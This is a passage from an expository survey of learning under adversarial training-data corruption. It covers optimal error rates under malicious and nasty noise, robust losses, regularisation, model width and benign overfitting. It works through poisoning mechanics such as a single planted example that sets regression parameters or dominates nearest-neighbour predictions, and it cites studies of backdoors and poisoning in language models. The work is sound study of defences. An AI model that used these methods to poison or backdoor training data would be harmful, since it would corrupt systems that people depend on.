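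The two terms stay separate only if the learner sees examples with both labels. Kearns and Li also studied learners that receive only positive examples, such as a filter trained only on spam. They required the error to be below ε on spam and also below ε on legitimate mail. For conjunctions over m words, the tolerable rate of malicious noise is then below ε/(m − 1). With 101 words and ε at 10 per cent, the learner can tolerate fewer than one corrupted example in a thousand.

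The proof uses m possible targets, each of which excludes a different one of m inputs from the spam class. The other m − 1 inputs share a total probability of ε, so each appears rarely, and the adversary needs few corrupted examples to insert the excluded input equally often. The learner then cannot identify which of the m inputs is legitimate. If it labels them all as spam, it may misclassify all legitimate mail, because that mail may consist entirely of the excluded input.

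### Predictions by coin toss

Both lower bounds assume that the hypothesis gives a fixed answer for each input. A hypothesis that labels each new email from A by a fair coin toss misclassifies half of A's mail whichever target is true, so its risk is η/(2(1 − η)) under malicious noise and η under nasty noise. Kearns and Li remark that their results also hold for randomised hypotheses, but for those the two-target argument gives only half the original bound.

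A randomised hypothesis assigns each input a probability of the label "spam", and its risk is an average over new examples and the coin tosses that choose their labels. Blanc compares this with weather forecasting, where a probability tells people more than a yes or no. Tossing a new coin for each email from A is more reliable than tossing one coin during training and labelling all of A's mail accordingly. The expected error is the same, but with a single toss the learner has a one-half chance of misclassifying everything A sends, whereas with new tosses the error on A's mail stays near one half.

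In most problems, a learner cannot find the disputed inputs by looking for tied votes, because few inputs occur twice. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues reached the best possible rate, half of η/(1 − η), but only with a sample larger than the number of possible inputs. With a sample proportional to d, they reached six sevenths of η/(1 − η), or about 9.5 per cent at η = 10 per cent, and their method required solving a hard combinatorial problem. They asked whether a sample of reasonable size could achieve the best possible rate. Blanc proved in 2026 that on the order of d/ε² examples are enough to bring the risk within ε of that rate.

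### One hypothesis for every candidate target

Blanc's learner does not know which examples are genuine. It therefore looks for a hypothesis that meets the following condition for every rule c in the class, and so for the true target too:

expected mistakes on the examples that fit c ≤ ½ × the number of examples that do not fit c

Only the adversary's examples can be inconsistent with the true target, and there are about ηn of them. The hypothesis therefore makes at most ηn/2 expected mistakes on the (1 − η)n genuine examples, an error rate of at most η/(2(1 − η)).

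To write the condition as a loss, let labels be +1 or −1 and let h̄(x), between −1 and 1, be the average prediction at x. The condition holds when the average of

c(x)y(2 − h̄(x)y) − h̄(x)y

over the sample is at most zero. An example that fits c contributes four times the probability of a mistake on it, and an example that does not fit c contributes −2.

This loss is linear in h̄ when c is fixed and linear in c when h̄ is fixed, so we can treat the problem as a game in which one player picks a hypothesis to minimise the loss and the other picks a rule to maximise it. Von Neumann's minimax theorem says that the order of play does not matter if both players may randomise. To prove that a single hypothesis satisfies the condition for all rules, it is therefore enough to show that for any weighting of the rules, some hypothesis satisfies the condition on average. This is much easier, because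 the hypothesis may depend on the weights and we can check one input at a time.

Suppose that rules with 60 per cent of the weight classify an email as spam, and that the hypothesis classifies it as spam with probability q. If the training label is "spam", rules with 60 per cent of the weight fit the example, and the condition becomes 0.6(1 − q) ≤ 0.4/2, so q must be at least 2/3. If the label is "legitimate", the condition becomes 0.4q ≤ 0.6/2, so q must be at most 3/4. Any q from 2/3 to 3/4 therefore satisfies the condition for either label. In general, if t is the weighted average of the rules' predictions, h̄ may take any value between 2t/(1 + t) and 2t/(1 − t).

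Blanc's hypothesis stays inside this range at every t. With probability 16/19 it takes a majority vote of seven rules drawn according to their weights, and otherwise it uses a single rule drawn the same way. In the example it predicts spam about 69 per cent of the time. Majority votes of seven rules form a class whose VC dimension is still of order d, so good performance on the genuine training examples carries over to new data within the usual VC bounds.

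To find the weights, the algorithm starts with any rule in the class, then uses a weighted form of ERM to find the rule whose condition the current hypothesis violates most. It shifts some weight to that rule and repeats the search, for on the order of 1/ε rounds. This makes the learner about as fast as ERM, so it is not fast for conjunctions, for which ERM is NP-hard.

### Removed examples and trusted inputs

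The same learner achieves an error of 1.5η under nasty noise. In expectation, it makes at most ηn/2 mistakes on the examples the adversary left alone. In the worst case, it is also wrong on all ηn examples the adversary removed, which brings the total to 1.5ηn. Blanc and colleagues' conversion from malicious to nasty noise gives the same figure.

Blanc also proved that 1.5η is optimal when the input distribution is unknown. Suppose that A and B each send a share η of all mail, and that the rest comes from many small senders. The adversary removes B's genuine emails and leaves only a few with the wrong label, so that B looks like another small sender. It uses the rest of its budget to add wrongly labelled emails from A until A's labels are evenly split. The learner can toss a coin for A, which adds η/2 to its error. But it cannot tell which of the apparent small senders is B. Its best choice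 is to trust their labels, nearly all of which are correct, so it misclassifies all of B's mail, which adds η. The total error is 1.5η, less a correction of order 1/d, for η up to about one third.

This attack works because the learner does not know how much mail B normally sends. A learner that does know can see that B's mail has almost disappeared and toss a coin for B as well as for A, for a total error of η. Blanc shows that a learner that knows the input distribution can always achieve an error close to η.

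The general method estimates how many corruptions each candidate target would imply. For a rule c and a set F of inputs, the learner computes

(share of the sample that disagrees with c or lies in F) − (probability of F under the known distribution)

If c is the true target, this difference is close to zero on the clean sample, where no example disagrees with c and F has roughly its normal share. Each corruption changes the difference by at most 1/n, so on the corrupted sample it cannot exceed η by more than sampling error. Blanc's proof uses randomised versions of F and applies the minimax theorem again to show that there is a single hypothesis whose error against every rule c is at most the largest such difference for c. Its error against the true target is therefore at most about η.

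The learner can replace a full description of the distribution with about d/ε⁴ unlabelled examples, up to logarithmic factors, alongside about d/ε² labelled ones. The unlabelled examples can reduce the unavoidable error from 1.5η to η, but they must be free of corruption. A spam filter could not simply take them from its incoming mail, because attackers write some of it. Blanc leaves open whether an efficient algorithm can reach η in this setting, even with a fast routine for ERM.

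If the adversary can change only labels, the training inputs still follow the true distribution, and the learner can achieve error η without extra data. The learner looks for a hypothesis that agrees with each rule c at least as often as the training labels do. The labels disagree with the true target on at most a share η of the sample, so the hypothesis does too. Memorising the training labels would satisfy this condition but would not help predict labels for new inputs. Blanc instead uses majority votes over about 1/ε² rules, which raises the required sample to roughly d/ε⁴ examples. Achieving an error of 1.01η + ε requires only about d/ε. Research on algorithmic fairness uses nearly the same condition, called multiaccuracy, in which the rules represent groups of people and the predictor must be unbiased on each group.

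The table gives the lowest risk that a learner can guarantee for all classes and targets as the sample grows, when η is 10 per cent. The last column shows, up to constants and logarithmic factors, how many examples bring a randomised learner within ε of its limit.

| Attack | Deterministic hypothesis | Randomised hypothesis | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | η/(1 − η) = 11.1% | η/(2(1 − η)) = 5.6% | d/ε² |
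| Nasty noise, input distribution unknown | 2η = 20% | 1.5η = 15% | d/ε² |
| Nasty noise, input distribution known | 2η = 20% | η = 10% | d/ε² |
| Label changes only (agnostic or nasty classification noise) | 2η = 20% | η = 10% | d/ε⁴ |

### What the lower rates require

A deterministic rule can match the randomised rates unless a single input accounts for a large share of the distribution. To build such a rule, the learner tosses the coin once for each possible input and keeps the result. Some inputs then always get the wrong label, but these mistakes average out across inputs if each input has a small probability. Blanc proves that the error rises by at most a constant times √(p ln(1/δ)), where p is the largest probability of any single input. If no email makes up more than a millionth of all mail and δ is 1 per cent, this expression is about 0.2 percentage points.

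With a heavy input such as A, one coin toss decides whether the learner is right about a large share of the mail. A filter that looks only at the sender has heavy inputs, while one that reads the full text has few. Blanc suggests that a learner can memorise the labels of heavy inputs. Memorising does not help when the training labels are tied, as they are in the lower bound, so somebody would have to supply a trustworthy label. This is feasible because at most ten inputs can each account for a tenth of the mail.

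The randomised rates also require hypotheses outside the original class. Suppose exactly one of ten equally active senders sends spam, and the class contains the ten rules of the form "only this sender sends spam". An adversary with η at 10 per cent relabels all the spammer's mail as legitimate. Every training label is now "legitimate", so the learner cannot tell who the spammer is.

If the learner must choose at random among the ten rules, it gives at least one of them a probability of at most one tenth. When that rule is the target, the learner picks the wrong sender at least 90 per cent of the time and then misclassifies two senders' mail, so its average error is at least 18 per cent. The rule "nobody sends spam" would misclassify only the spammer's mail, an error of 10 per cent, but it is not in the class. A majority vote of three different rules from the class gives that rule, because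 no sender gets more than one vote.

ERM is the best deterministic method against malicious, nasty and label-only attacks, but no randomised learner is optimal for both malicious and label-only attacks. Suppose that two thirds of sender A's training labels say "spam". Under malicious noise, A may be a spammer whose "legitimate" labels are all forged, and achieving the optimal rate then requires predicting spam at least three quarters of the time. Under a label-only attack, A may be a legitimate sender with two thirds of its labels flipped, and achieving the optimal rate then requires predicting spam at most two thirds of the time. The choice of an optimal learner therefore depends on the kind of attack. If that is unknown, Blanc's learner for malicious noise is still an option, since its error under label-only attacks is at most about 1.5η, compared with 2η for the best deterministic rule.

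## Model complexity against fit when the data are corrupted

The bound for ERM under nasty noise adds a corruption term, 2η, to a complexity term that grows with the VC dimension d. A simple classifier shows where both terms come from. Inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the learner has n = 1,000 training examples. The learner divides the interval into m equal cells and predicts the most common training label in each cell. This is ERM over all rules that give each cell a single label. This class of rules has d = m, because it can label one point per cell in every possible way but cannot give two points in the same cell different labels.

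Suppose the true label switches between 0 and 1 at four places. Each cell is given only one label, so even the best available rule may misclassify up to half of a cell that contains a switch. With m cells, the risk of that rule, known as the approximation error, is at most 4/(2m), which is 20 per cent with 10 cells, 2 per cent with 100 and 0.2 per cent with 1,000. The excess error, also known as the estimation error, grows with the number of cells. Almost every cell contains training examples when there are 100 cells, but about 37 per cent contain none when there are 1,000, and guessing in those cells adds about 18 percentage points of error. On clean data, 100 cells is the best of the three choices.

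### What fifty flipped labels can do

Suppose an adversary flips 50 labels, so that η is 5 per cent, and count a tied cell as lost. Away from the switches, all the labels in a cell agree. With 10 cells, each holds about 100 examples, so 50 flips tie one cell and lose 10 per cent of the input space. With 100 cells, each holds about 10 examples, so 50 flips tie ten cells and again lose 10 per cent. In general, tying one of m cells takes about n/(2m) flips and loses 1/m of the input space. Each flip therefore loses 2/n of the space whatever m is, provided that cells hold several examples each, and the 50 flips together lose 2η.

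Model complexity matters much more when the adversary wants an error at one particular input, say 0.73. Causing that error takes 50 flips if the model has 10 cells, but only 5 if it has 100.

Real samples do not spread evenly across cells, which lets the adversary do more damage to the finer classifier. With 100 cells, some hold only four or five examples by chance. An adversary who sees the sample can attack those first and tie about 16 cells with 50 flips, compared with 10 cells if the examples were spread evenly. With 10 cells, even the smallest typically holds about 85 examples, so 50 flips can still tie only one. The complexity term in the ERM bound allows for this extra damage.

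Noisy data are easier to attack. Suppose the input does not fully determine the label, and the clean labels in every cell split 60 to 40. Ten flips then tie a cell of 100 examples, and a single flip ties a cell of ten. Fifty flips can change the prediction on half of the input space. Each changed prediction does less harm than it would with noiseless labels, because the error rate in the cell rises only from 40 to 60 per cent, so average error still goes up by 10 points. But overturning any given prediction takes only a fifth as many flips. For attacks on a single test point, *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) proves a general lower bound of order √(dη) on the excess error.

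| | 10 cells | 100 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Flips to tie a cell whose labels agree | 50 | 5 |
| Flips to tie a cell split 60 to 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Inputs affected by 50 flips, labels agree | 10% | 10% |
| Inputs affected by 50 flips, labels split 60 to 40 | 50% | 50% |
| Rise in average error in both cases | 10 points | 10 points |

Even without an adversary, a cell whose true label split is 60 to 40 will show a tie or the wrong majority about 37 per cent of the time if it holds ten examples, and about 3 per cent of the time if it holds 100.

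### The pull of a single example

A vote caps the effect of each example, but many learners have no such cap. Robust statistics, the study of estimates that withstand a small share of bad data, offers two measures of the difference, and Barreno and colleagues recommended both for comparing learning procedures. The breakdown point is the smallest share of the data that an adversary must control to move the result as far as it likes. The influence function measures the effect of a very small contamination at a value z. If T(P) is the result on clean data from a distribution P, and a share t of the data moves to z, then

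IF(z) = the limit, as t goes to 0, of (T(contaminated data) − T(P)) / t

The ten measurements 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7 have a mean and a median of 5. If an adversary replaces the 7 with 1,000, the mean rises to 104.3 and the median stays at 5. With four replacements, the adversary can raise the median to at most 6.5, by replacing the four lowest values with huge ones. One replacement is enough to move the mean anywhere, but moving the median anywhere takes five of the ten, so the median's breakdown point is one half.

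The influence function of the mean at a data point z is z minus the mean, which has no upper limit. For the median it is ±1/(2f), where f is the density of the data at the median, so it does not depend on how far z is from the median. On normally distributed data with a standard deviation of 1, moving 1 per cent of the values to a point 1,000 above the mean shifts the mean by about 10 and the median by about 0.013.

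The mean and the median behave differently because they minimise different losses. The mean minimises the sum of squared distances to the data, so an example's influence grows with its distance. The median minimises the sum of absolute distances, which gives every example equal influence. The Huber loss is squared for small errors and absolute for large ones, which keeps most of the mean's precision on clean data while limiting the influence of any one example. A bounded loss also limits how much each example can add to the training loss. If the loss on each example lies between 0 and 1, corrupting one of n examples changes any hypothesis's average training loss by at most 1/n, and the difference in average loss between the best hypothesis and any other by at most 2/n.

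*Robust Nonparametric Regression under Poisoning Attack* (Zhao and Wan, 2023) studies a learner that predicts a number from nearby training examples. The learner uses the Huber loss, which limits the pull of each example. This greatly reduces the effect of altered examples, but the learner remains vulnerable when an adversary concentrates many of them in one small region. Zhao and Wan address this by limiting how fast the prediction may change from one input to the next. The corrected learner comes close to the best possible error for any number of altered examples.

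A loss that limits the effect of extreme labels may still not limit the effect of extreme inputs. *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) proves that one planted example can make linear or logistic regression return any parameters the adversary wants. Suppose that 1,000 honest examples lie exactly on the line y = 2x and that their squared inputs sum to 1,000. An adversary who wants a slope of −3 can get it by adding one example with x = 5,000 and y = −15,001.

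1. Least squares settles where the pulls of all examples cancel, and an example's pull is its error times its input.
2. At slope −3, the honest examples pull back towards 2 with a total strength of 5 × 1,000 = 5,000.
3. The model predicts −15,000 for the planted example, an error of only 1. Its pull is 1 × 5,000, in the opposite direction.

Restricting inputs to a plausible range blocks this attack. ERM that minimises the number of mistakes is immune to it, because each example counts at most once. The 2η bound applies to that kind of ERM, but most practical learners minimise a smoother loss that is easier to compute.

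Robust methods can work nearly as well as standard ones on clean data. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, compared two versions of the network monitor that attackers had slowly poisoned with junk traffic. The original fitted the main directions of variation in the traffic with a method that gives outliers great weight. The robust version detected attacks about as well on unpoisoned data. With 10 per cent junk traffic, the original became much worse at telling attacks from normal surges, while the robust version became only slightly worse.

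### What regularisation can and cannot do

Regularisation also limits an example's influence. In the cell classifier, suppose the learner minimises the number of training errors plus λ = 3 for every place where two neighbouring cells get different labels. Spoiling one of the 100 cells in the middle of a uniform stretch creates two such changes, so the flipped labels must outnumber the honest ones by six. This takes 8 flips instead of 5, and spoiling ten scattered cells takes 80 instead of 50. But ten adjacent cells also create only two changes, so spoiling them takes only 53 flips. The penalty also erases real detail. If one cell truly differs from its neighbours and holds fewer than six examples, the learner gives it its neighbours' label.

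Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, gives a formula for the same effect in kernel ridge regression, which predicts from an input's similarity to the training examples and penalises large weights. Suppose that c nearly identical poisoned examples sit close to a test input and that other examples have little effect there. They then move the prediction a fraction

c / (nλ + c)

of the way to their own label. With n = 1,000 and λ = 0.1, one poisoned example moves it by 1 per cent, ten by 9 per cent, 100 by half and 900 by 90 per cent. The penalty works like a fixed number of opposing votes, and a large enough coordinated group outvotes it. Ten honest examples of a rare pattern get the same 9 per cent.

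A penalty on large parameters also does not protect against an attacker whose target model has small ones. Hoang argues informally that, when the learner also caps each example's influence, such a penalty rules out models whose parameter vector is longer than 1/λ but barely hinders an attack that aims for a much shorter one. According to *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025), a single poisoned example can plant a hidden trigger in a regularised linear model.

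A different penalty discourages predictions that change sharply with the input. Granziol proves that strengthening this penalty always worsens the fit to the training labels in kernel regression. In tests on image networks, the penalty made trigger attacks less successful but always lowered accuracy on the test set.

### Wider networks under poisoning

On clean data, neural networks often generalise better as they get wider, even when they have far more parameters than training examples. Wang, Mianjy and Arora (2021), in *Robust Learning for Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked whether this holds under poisoning. Their theorems concern networks with one hidden layer, whose width is its number of units. The learner uses stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each example to reduce the loss on it. The theorems assume that an infinitely wide network of this type could separate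 the two classes with a margin γ.

| Regime | Attack | Limit on the attack | Error bound, up to logarithmic factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Alters inputs, keeps labels | Total change of order γ²√n | 1/(γ²√n) |
| B | Alters inputs, keeps labels | Each change at most about 1/√(width × input dimension) | 1/(γ²n) |
| C | Flips each label with probability β | β of order 1/√n | 1/(γ²√n) |

In regimes A and C, the share of the data that the adversary corrupts must shrink as the sample grows. With 60,000 examples, a share of 1/√n is about 245 flipped labels, or 0.4 per cent. In regime B, the adversary may alter every example, but only very slightly.

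All three guarantees require a network width of at least order 1/γ⁸, where γ is the margin, and none applies above some upper limit on width. At a margin of 0.1, the minimum is on the order of 100 million units, far more than in any network Wang and colleagues tested. For altered inputs, the upper limit arises because the proof bounds how much a change to an input can alter the loss, and this bound grows with the square root of the width. The theorems therefore do not cover very wide networks, but this does not prove that such networks do worse, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

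The evidence of harm comes from the experiments, which trained convolutional networks with widths from 10 to 100,000 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. On clean data, accuracy rose steadily with width. In each of the three poisoning regimes, it rose, levelled off and then fell as width increased.

Wrong labels can cause the same decline without an adversary. Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, split test loss into bias and variance. Bias is the error of the average prediction over many training sets, and variance is how much predictions spread around that average. In a model simple enough to solve exactly, bias falls as width grows, but random label noise adds a variance term that rises with width. This term is proportional to the noise divided by the sample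 size, so with enough noise an intermediate width is best.

Xue and colleagues found the same pattern in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR. On MNIST with 60 per cent wrong labels, loss rose again at large widths when they used a twentieth of the data, but not half. Stronger regularisation made the rise larger because it helped intermediate widths most. On CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent wrong labels, the rise appeared at λ = 0.001 but not at 0.0005. An inverted U under poisoning is therefore weak evidence that adversaries exploit width in some special way.

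For linear and logistic regression, Hoang proves that size can help an adversary even when the learner clips each example's pull to a fixed length. If honest inputs point in random directions, their pulls in a space of p dimensions are nearly perpendicular and mostly cancel. The average honest pull has at most 12/√p of the clipped length, while poisoned examples can all pull the same way. Once

p ≥ 169 × (honest examples / poisoned examples)²

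the adversary can, with high probability, make any model it chooses a point where training stops. At one poisoned example per hundred honest ones, this takes about 1.7 million parameters. In the cell classifier, by contrast, the damage per flip did not grow with m, because each example affects only one cell. Here a planted input can affect every parameter at once. The result depends on that control over inputs, and Hoang expects attacks that only flip labels to be far weaker in high dimensions.

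Hoang's experiments used other robust averages, on synthetic data, MNIST and a similar set of clothing images. As the number of parameters grew, error first fell and then rose. On the synthetic data, the model size with the lowest error shrank as the number of poisoned examples grew. The attacks inserted false gradients directly into training instead of planting examples that would produce them, so the results may overstate what an adversary with access only to the data can do.

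Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matched language models on clean and poisoned text and compared their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts held-out clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was close to Cηᵃ, where η is the corruption rate and a was not a whole number. Both C and a increased with model size. A larger C means more damage at high corruption rates, but a larger a means the damage shrinks faster as η falls, so larger models are not necessarily damaged more at every rate.

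A smooth loss would normally give a = 2, because the parameters shift in proportion to η and error near the optimum grows with the square of the shift. Halder and colleagues obtain other exponents from regression on data with rare but informative extreme values. The learner clips these values. A low threshold discards genuine information, and a high one lets in more of the poison. If the chance of a value above u is u^(−k), the best threshold gives an excess error proportional to

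- η^(2 − 2/k) when examples far outnumber parameters
- η^(k/(k + 2)) when parameters grow in proportion to examples

At k = 3, halving the corruption rate divides the excess error by about 2.5 in the first case but only 1.5 in the second. In this model, removing part of the poison therefore helps less when there are many parameters relative to the data. It is still a hypothesis that the same mechanism operates in language models.

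Evidence is mixed on whether larger models are more vulnerable to attacks that target a particular behaviour instead of average error. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), the attack never worked on an image model with 1 million parameters but worked reliably on one with 30 million. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), attacks meant to bias language models towards 30 public figures succeeded for more of those figures in a model with 27 billion parameters than in models with 12 or 4 billion. But *PoisonForge* (2026) found no consistent relation between size and vulnerability in 12 language models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Proven guarantees of robustness tend to weaken with size. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) reports looser bounds for wider and deeper networks, though a looser bound does not necessarily mean that the model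 is more vulnerable.

### The "no free lunch" theorem

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, argued that resisting an adversary takes a more complex class, which in turn needs more data. They called the resulting tension a "no free lunch" property. Let L be the lowest risk available in a class H, and let an attacker be present with probability q. The attacker changes the test inputs so that even the best rule in H for the new inputs has a loss of L + α. Their first theorem states that the learner's expected loss is at least

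(1 − q)L + q(L + α) = L + qα

The second theorem applies to a richer class whose best rule has a loss β lower on every distribution. Some rule in that class then has an expected loss of at most L + qα − β. With L at 5 per cent, α at 20 points and q at 10 per cent, the first theorem gives an expected loss of at least 7 per cent. If β is 3 points, some rule in the richer class has an expected loss of at most 4 per cent.

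These theorems concern altered test inputs and assume clean training data, so they do not show how complexity affects a learner whose training data an adversary has corrupted. They also assume so much data that the learner always finds the best rule in its class. This removes estimation error, the main disadvantage of a complex class, and leaves only the benefit of complexity. Papernot and colleagues add afterwards that a complex class can overfit a limited dataset. The trade-off in the theorem's name therefore depends on ordinary learning theory, not on the two proofs.

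The first theorem also assumes most of its conclusion, namely that some attack raises the loss of every rule in H by α. Papernot and colleagues leave open when such attacks exist. In the second theorem, the attack is designed to defeat H and does not change when the defender moves to the richer class. They acknowledge that the first theorem can apply again if the attacker adapts to the richer class.

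The second proof also has a gap. It takes the rule in the richer class that does best on the attacked inputs and assumes that this rule also improves on L by β when there is no attack. The definition of a richer class guarantees that improvement only for the rule that does best on clean inputs, which may be a different rule. The proof works if the same rule is best in both cases, as happens, for example, when the richer class contains a rule that is right everywhere.

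Experiments on altered test inputs partly support the claim that capacity helps. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) cites earlier work in which wider networks trained on altered images classified both altered and ordinary images more accurately. Its own measurements suggest that width does not improve every aspect of robustness.

Papernot and colleagues have a stronger case when they warn that an adversary can exploit a model class that is too simple. With 10 cells and four switches, the classifier may be wrong on up to 20 per cent of inputs before anyone attacks it, and an attacker at test time needs only to find those inputs.

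A class that is too simple can also be easier to poison. If the true label switches two fifths of the way across one of the 10 cells, the correct labels in that cell split 60 to 40. Flipping ten labels then ties the vote there, and the classifier becomes wrong on 6 per cent of all inputs and right on 4 per cent that it had previously misclassified. With 100 cells, the same ten flips make the classifier wrong in only two cells, or 2 per cent of inputs. Average error rises by 2 percentage points either way, but the coarser classifier gives three times as many inputs a new wrong answer.

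## Models that fit corrupted labels exactly

A classifier with 10 or 100 cells cannot fit 50 scattered wrong labels, because the correct labels in each cell outnumber them. Large neural networks, however, can fit almost any labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave random labels to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, and standard networks still reached zero training error. Fitting every training label exactly, including wrong ones, is called interpolation.

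A class that can fit any labels on n inputs has a VC dimension of at least n. The complexity term in the ERM bound, of order √(d/n), is then at least about 1, so the bound allows any error rate. Yet the same networks predict well when trained on real labels. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) cites another of Zhang's experiments, in which networks perfectly fitted a training set with many wrong labels and still classified new images reasonably well. Classical theory allows this result but does not explain it.

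### Three kinds of overfitting

Mallinar and colleagues proposed the usual classification in 2022. It depends on what happens to an interpolating learner's excess error as n grows while the noise rate stays the same:

- Overfitting is benign if the excess error falls to zero.
- It is tempered if the excess error settles at a positive constant and the predictions remain better than guessing.
- It is catastrophic if the error grows without limit or, in classification, if the predictions become no better than guessing.

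Harmful overfitting is a broader term for any case in which the excess error stays above a positive constant.

Training error is zero in all three cases, so it does not distinguish them. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) compares five learners on an artificial task where random label flips make the best possible error 15 per cent. Each input has 16 irrelevant bits and one informative feature with eight possible values. All five learners fit the 4,096 training labels almost perfectly. On new examples, a decision tree exceeds the best possible error by 13.1 percentage points, the nearest-neighbour rule by 12.5, gradient boosting by 6.4 and a random forest by 0.5.

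The fifth learner, which Nikolaou built for the purpose, exceeds it by only 0.1 points. It returns the stored label for any input it has already seen, and otherwise takes a majority vote among training examples with the same informative feature. There are 524,288 possible inputs, so a new input almost never matches a stored one. The overfitting is benign because what the learner memorises hardly affects its other predictions. *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018) shows that in less artificial cases a wrong label also spoils predictions in a small region around the mislabelled example, which raises adversarial risk even when average error is low.

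Image networks do not overfit benignly when many labels are wrong. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022) trained two networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, one with clean labels and one with 50 per cent label noise. The first classified 95 per cent of new images correctly, and the second 58 per cent. Among many networks trained on the noisy labels, performance on new images improved as networks fitted more of the correct labels and worsened as they fitted more of the wrong ones. *Benign Overfitting in Classification* (2022) also found that random labels harmed networks trained on CIFAR-10, but that widening the networks reduced the harm. However, Xue and colleagues saw loss rise again at large widths when there was enough noise.

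### The nearest-neighbour rule

The nearest-neighbour rule gives a new input the label of the closest training example. It interpolates, because the closest example to any training input is that input itself. Each of the previous section's 1,000 examples, spread at random between 0 and 1, sets the prediction for the region of inputs closer to it than to any other example. If an example's label is wrong, the prediction is wrong throughout its region.

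Random flips affect large and small regions alike, so flipping a share η of the labels makes the rule wrong on about a share η of inputs. More data make the regions smaller but also more numerous, so the error stays at η and the overfitting is tempered. If the test labels are noisy too, the rule's predictions differ from them at a rate of 2η(1 − η). Thomas Cover and Peter Hart found this limit in 1967, and Nikolaou derives it in a new way.

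An adversary would flip the labels that govern the largest regions. Each region reaches halfway to the next example on either side, so its length is half the sum of two gaps. Gaps between random points vary a great deal and follow an approximately exponential distribution. From this we can calculate that flipping the share η of labels with the largest regions makes the rule wrong on a share

(1 + u + u²/2)e^(−u), where u solves (1 + u)e^(−u) = η

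| Share of labels flipped (η) | Error after random flips | Error after chosen flips | 2η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3.9% | 2% |
| 5% | 5% | 14.8% | 10% |
| 10% | 10% | 25.5% | 20% |

The chosen flips cause a greater loss than the 2η that ERM over a simple class would incur with plenty of data. The classifier with 100 cells could also lose more than 2η, but the excess disappears with more data, as its cells even out. The nearest-neighbour regions stay just as uneven however many examples there are.

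A majority vote among the five nearest examples no longer interpolates the training labels. At η = 5 per cent, it reduces the error caused by random flips to about 0.1 per cent. It helps much less against an adversary, who can flip the labels of three in every five neighbouring examples along one stretch and make the rule wrong on at least 8 per cent of inputs.

If the adversary can also choose inputs, one example may be enough to determine almost all of a nearest-neighbour classifier's predictions. Suppose that inputs have 1,000 independent, normally distributed coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared distance between two inputs is about 2,000, and the squared distance from a new input to the closest of 1,000 training examples is typically about 1,750. The squared distance from a new input to an input of all zeros is only about 1,000. If the adversary plants an example at zero,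 it is therefore the nearest neighbour of practically every new input, and the classifier predicts its label.

The two-target argument for label changes makes no assumption about how the learner works, so some loss is unavoidable for any learner. No interpolating learner can therefore overfit benignly for every distribution and target when an adversary chooses which labels are wrong. Nikolaou's fifth learner, for instance, takes a majority vote in each of eight groups of about 512 examples. If the labels are otherwise clean, an adversary can overturn the vote in one group by flipping about 257 labels, or 6.3 per cent of the sample. The learner is then wrong on 12.5 per cent of inputs, or about 2η.

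### Where linear regression puts the noise

Bartlett and colleagues explain benign overfitting in linear regression when there are more parameters than examples. Many parameter vectors then fit the training labels exactly, and the learner picks the shortest one, called the minimum-norm interpolator. Gradient descent started from zero finds the same vector.

Suppose inputs have one important direction, with variance 1, and 100,000 minor directions, with variance 0.001 each. The true labels depend only on the important direction, but the observed labels also contain random noise with variance σ². There are 1,000 training examples.

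1. The minor part of each input has a squared length of about 100,000 × 0.001 = 100. The minor parts of two different inputs are nearly perpendicular, with an inner product of only about 0.3 in size.
2. If noise raises one example's label by 1, the learner can fit it by adding a hundredth of that example's minor part to the parameters.
3. This raises the prediction by 1 at that example, but changes it by only about 0.003 at a new input.
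4. Over 1,000 examples these changes have random signs and mostly cancel. Together they add about 0.01σ² to the squared error.

The learner has fitted all the noise, and about 1 per cent of it appears in its new predictions. The minimum-norm solution also uses the minor directions to fit part of the true signal, which multiplies the coefficient of the important direction by 1,000/(1,000 + 100), or about 0.91. A ridge penalty has the same effect.

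For the general conditions, let v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their main directions. Bartlett and colleagues measure how many directions effectively remain after the first k in two ways:

r_k = (v_(k+1) + v_(k+2) + …) / v_(k+1)

R_k = (v_(k+1) + v_(k+2) + …)² / (v²_(k+1) + v²_(k+2) + …)

If m directions with equal variance remain, both quantities equal m. (R_k is a rank, not a risk.) Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant times n. It separates the important directions from the minor ones. As long as k* is small compared with n, the noise adds an error of order

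σ²(k*/n + n/R_k*)

and overfitting is benign when three ratios go to zero as n grows:

- r₀/n, which means that the total variance is small enough for the signal to survive the shrinkage
- k*/n, which means that there are few important directions compared with examples
- n/R_k*, which means that there are many more minor directions than examples, with similar enough variances to share the noise

In the example, r₀ is 101, k* is 1 and R₁ is 100,000, so the noise term is about 0.011σ². These conditions are hard to meet if the distribution has infinitely many directions and stays fixed as n grows. Among variances that fall as 1/(kᵃ(ln k)ᵇ), only those with a = 1 and b > 1 meet them. The conditions are much easier to meet when the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the sample size, and each direction has a little variance.

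Other training methods favour solutions that are short by a different measure of length. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, prove that overfitting can be benign for a wide family of such measures, without the usual assumption that inputs are normally distributed. But overfitting can be catastrophic when the learner minimises the sum of the parameters' absolute values and each input coordinate takes only two values, of equal size and opposite sign. The excess error can then grow at least as fast as σ² log n.

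### Noise chosen to match the signal

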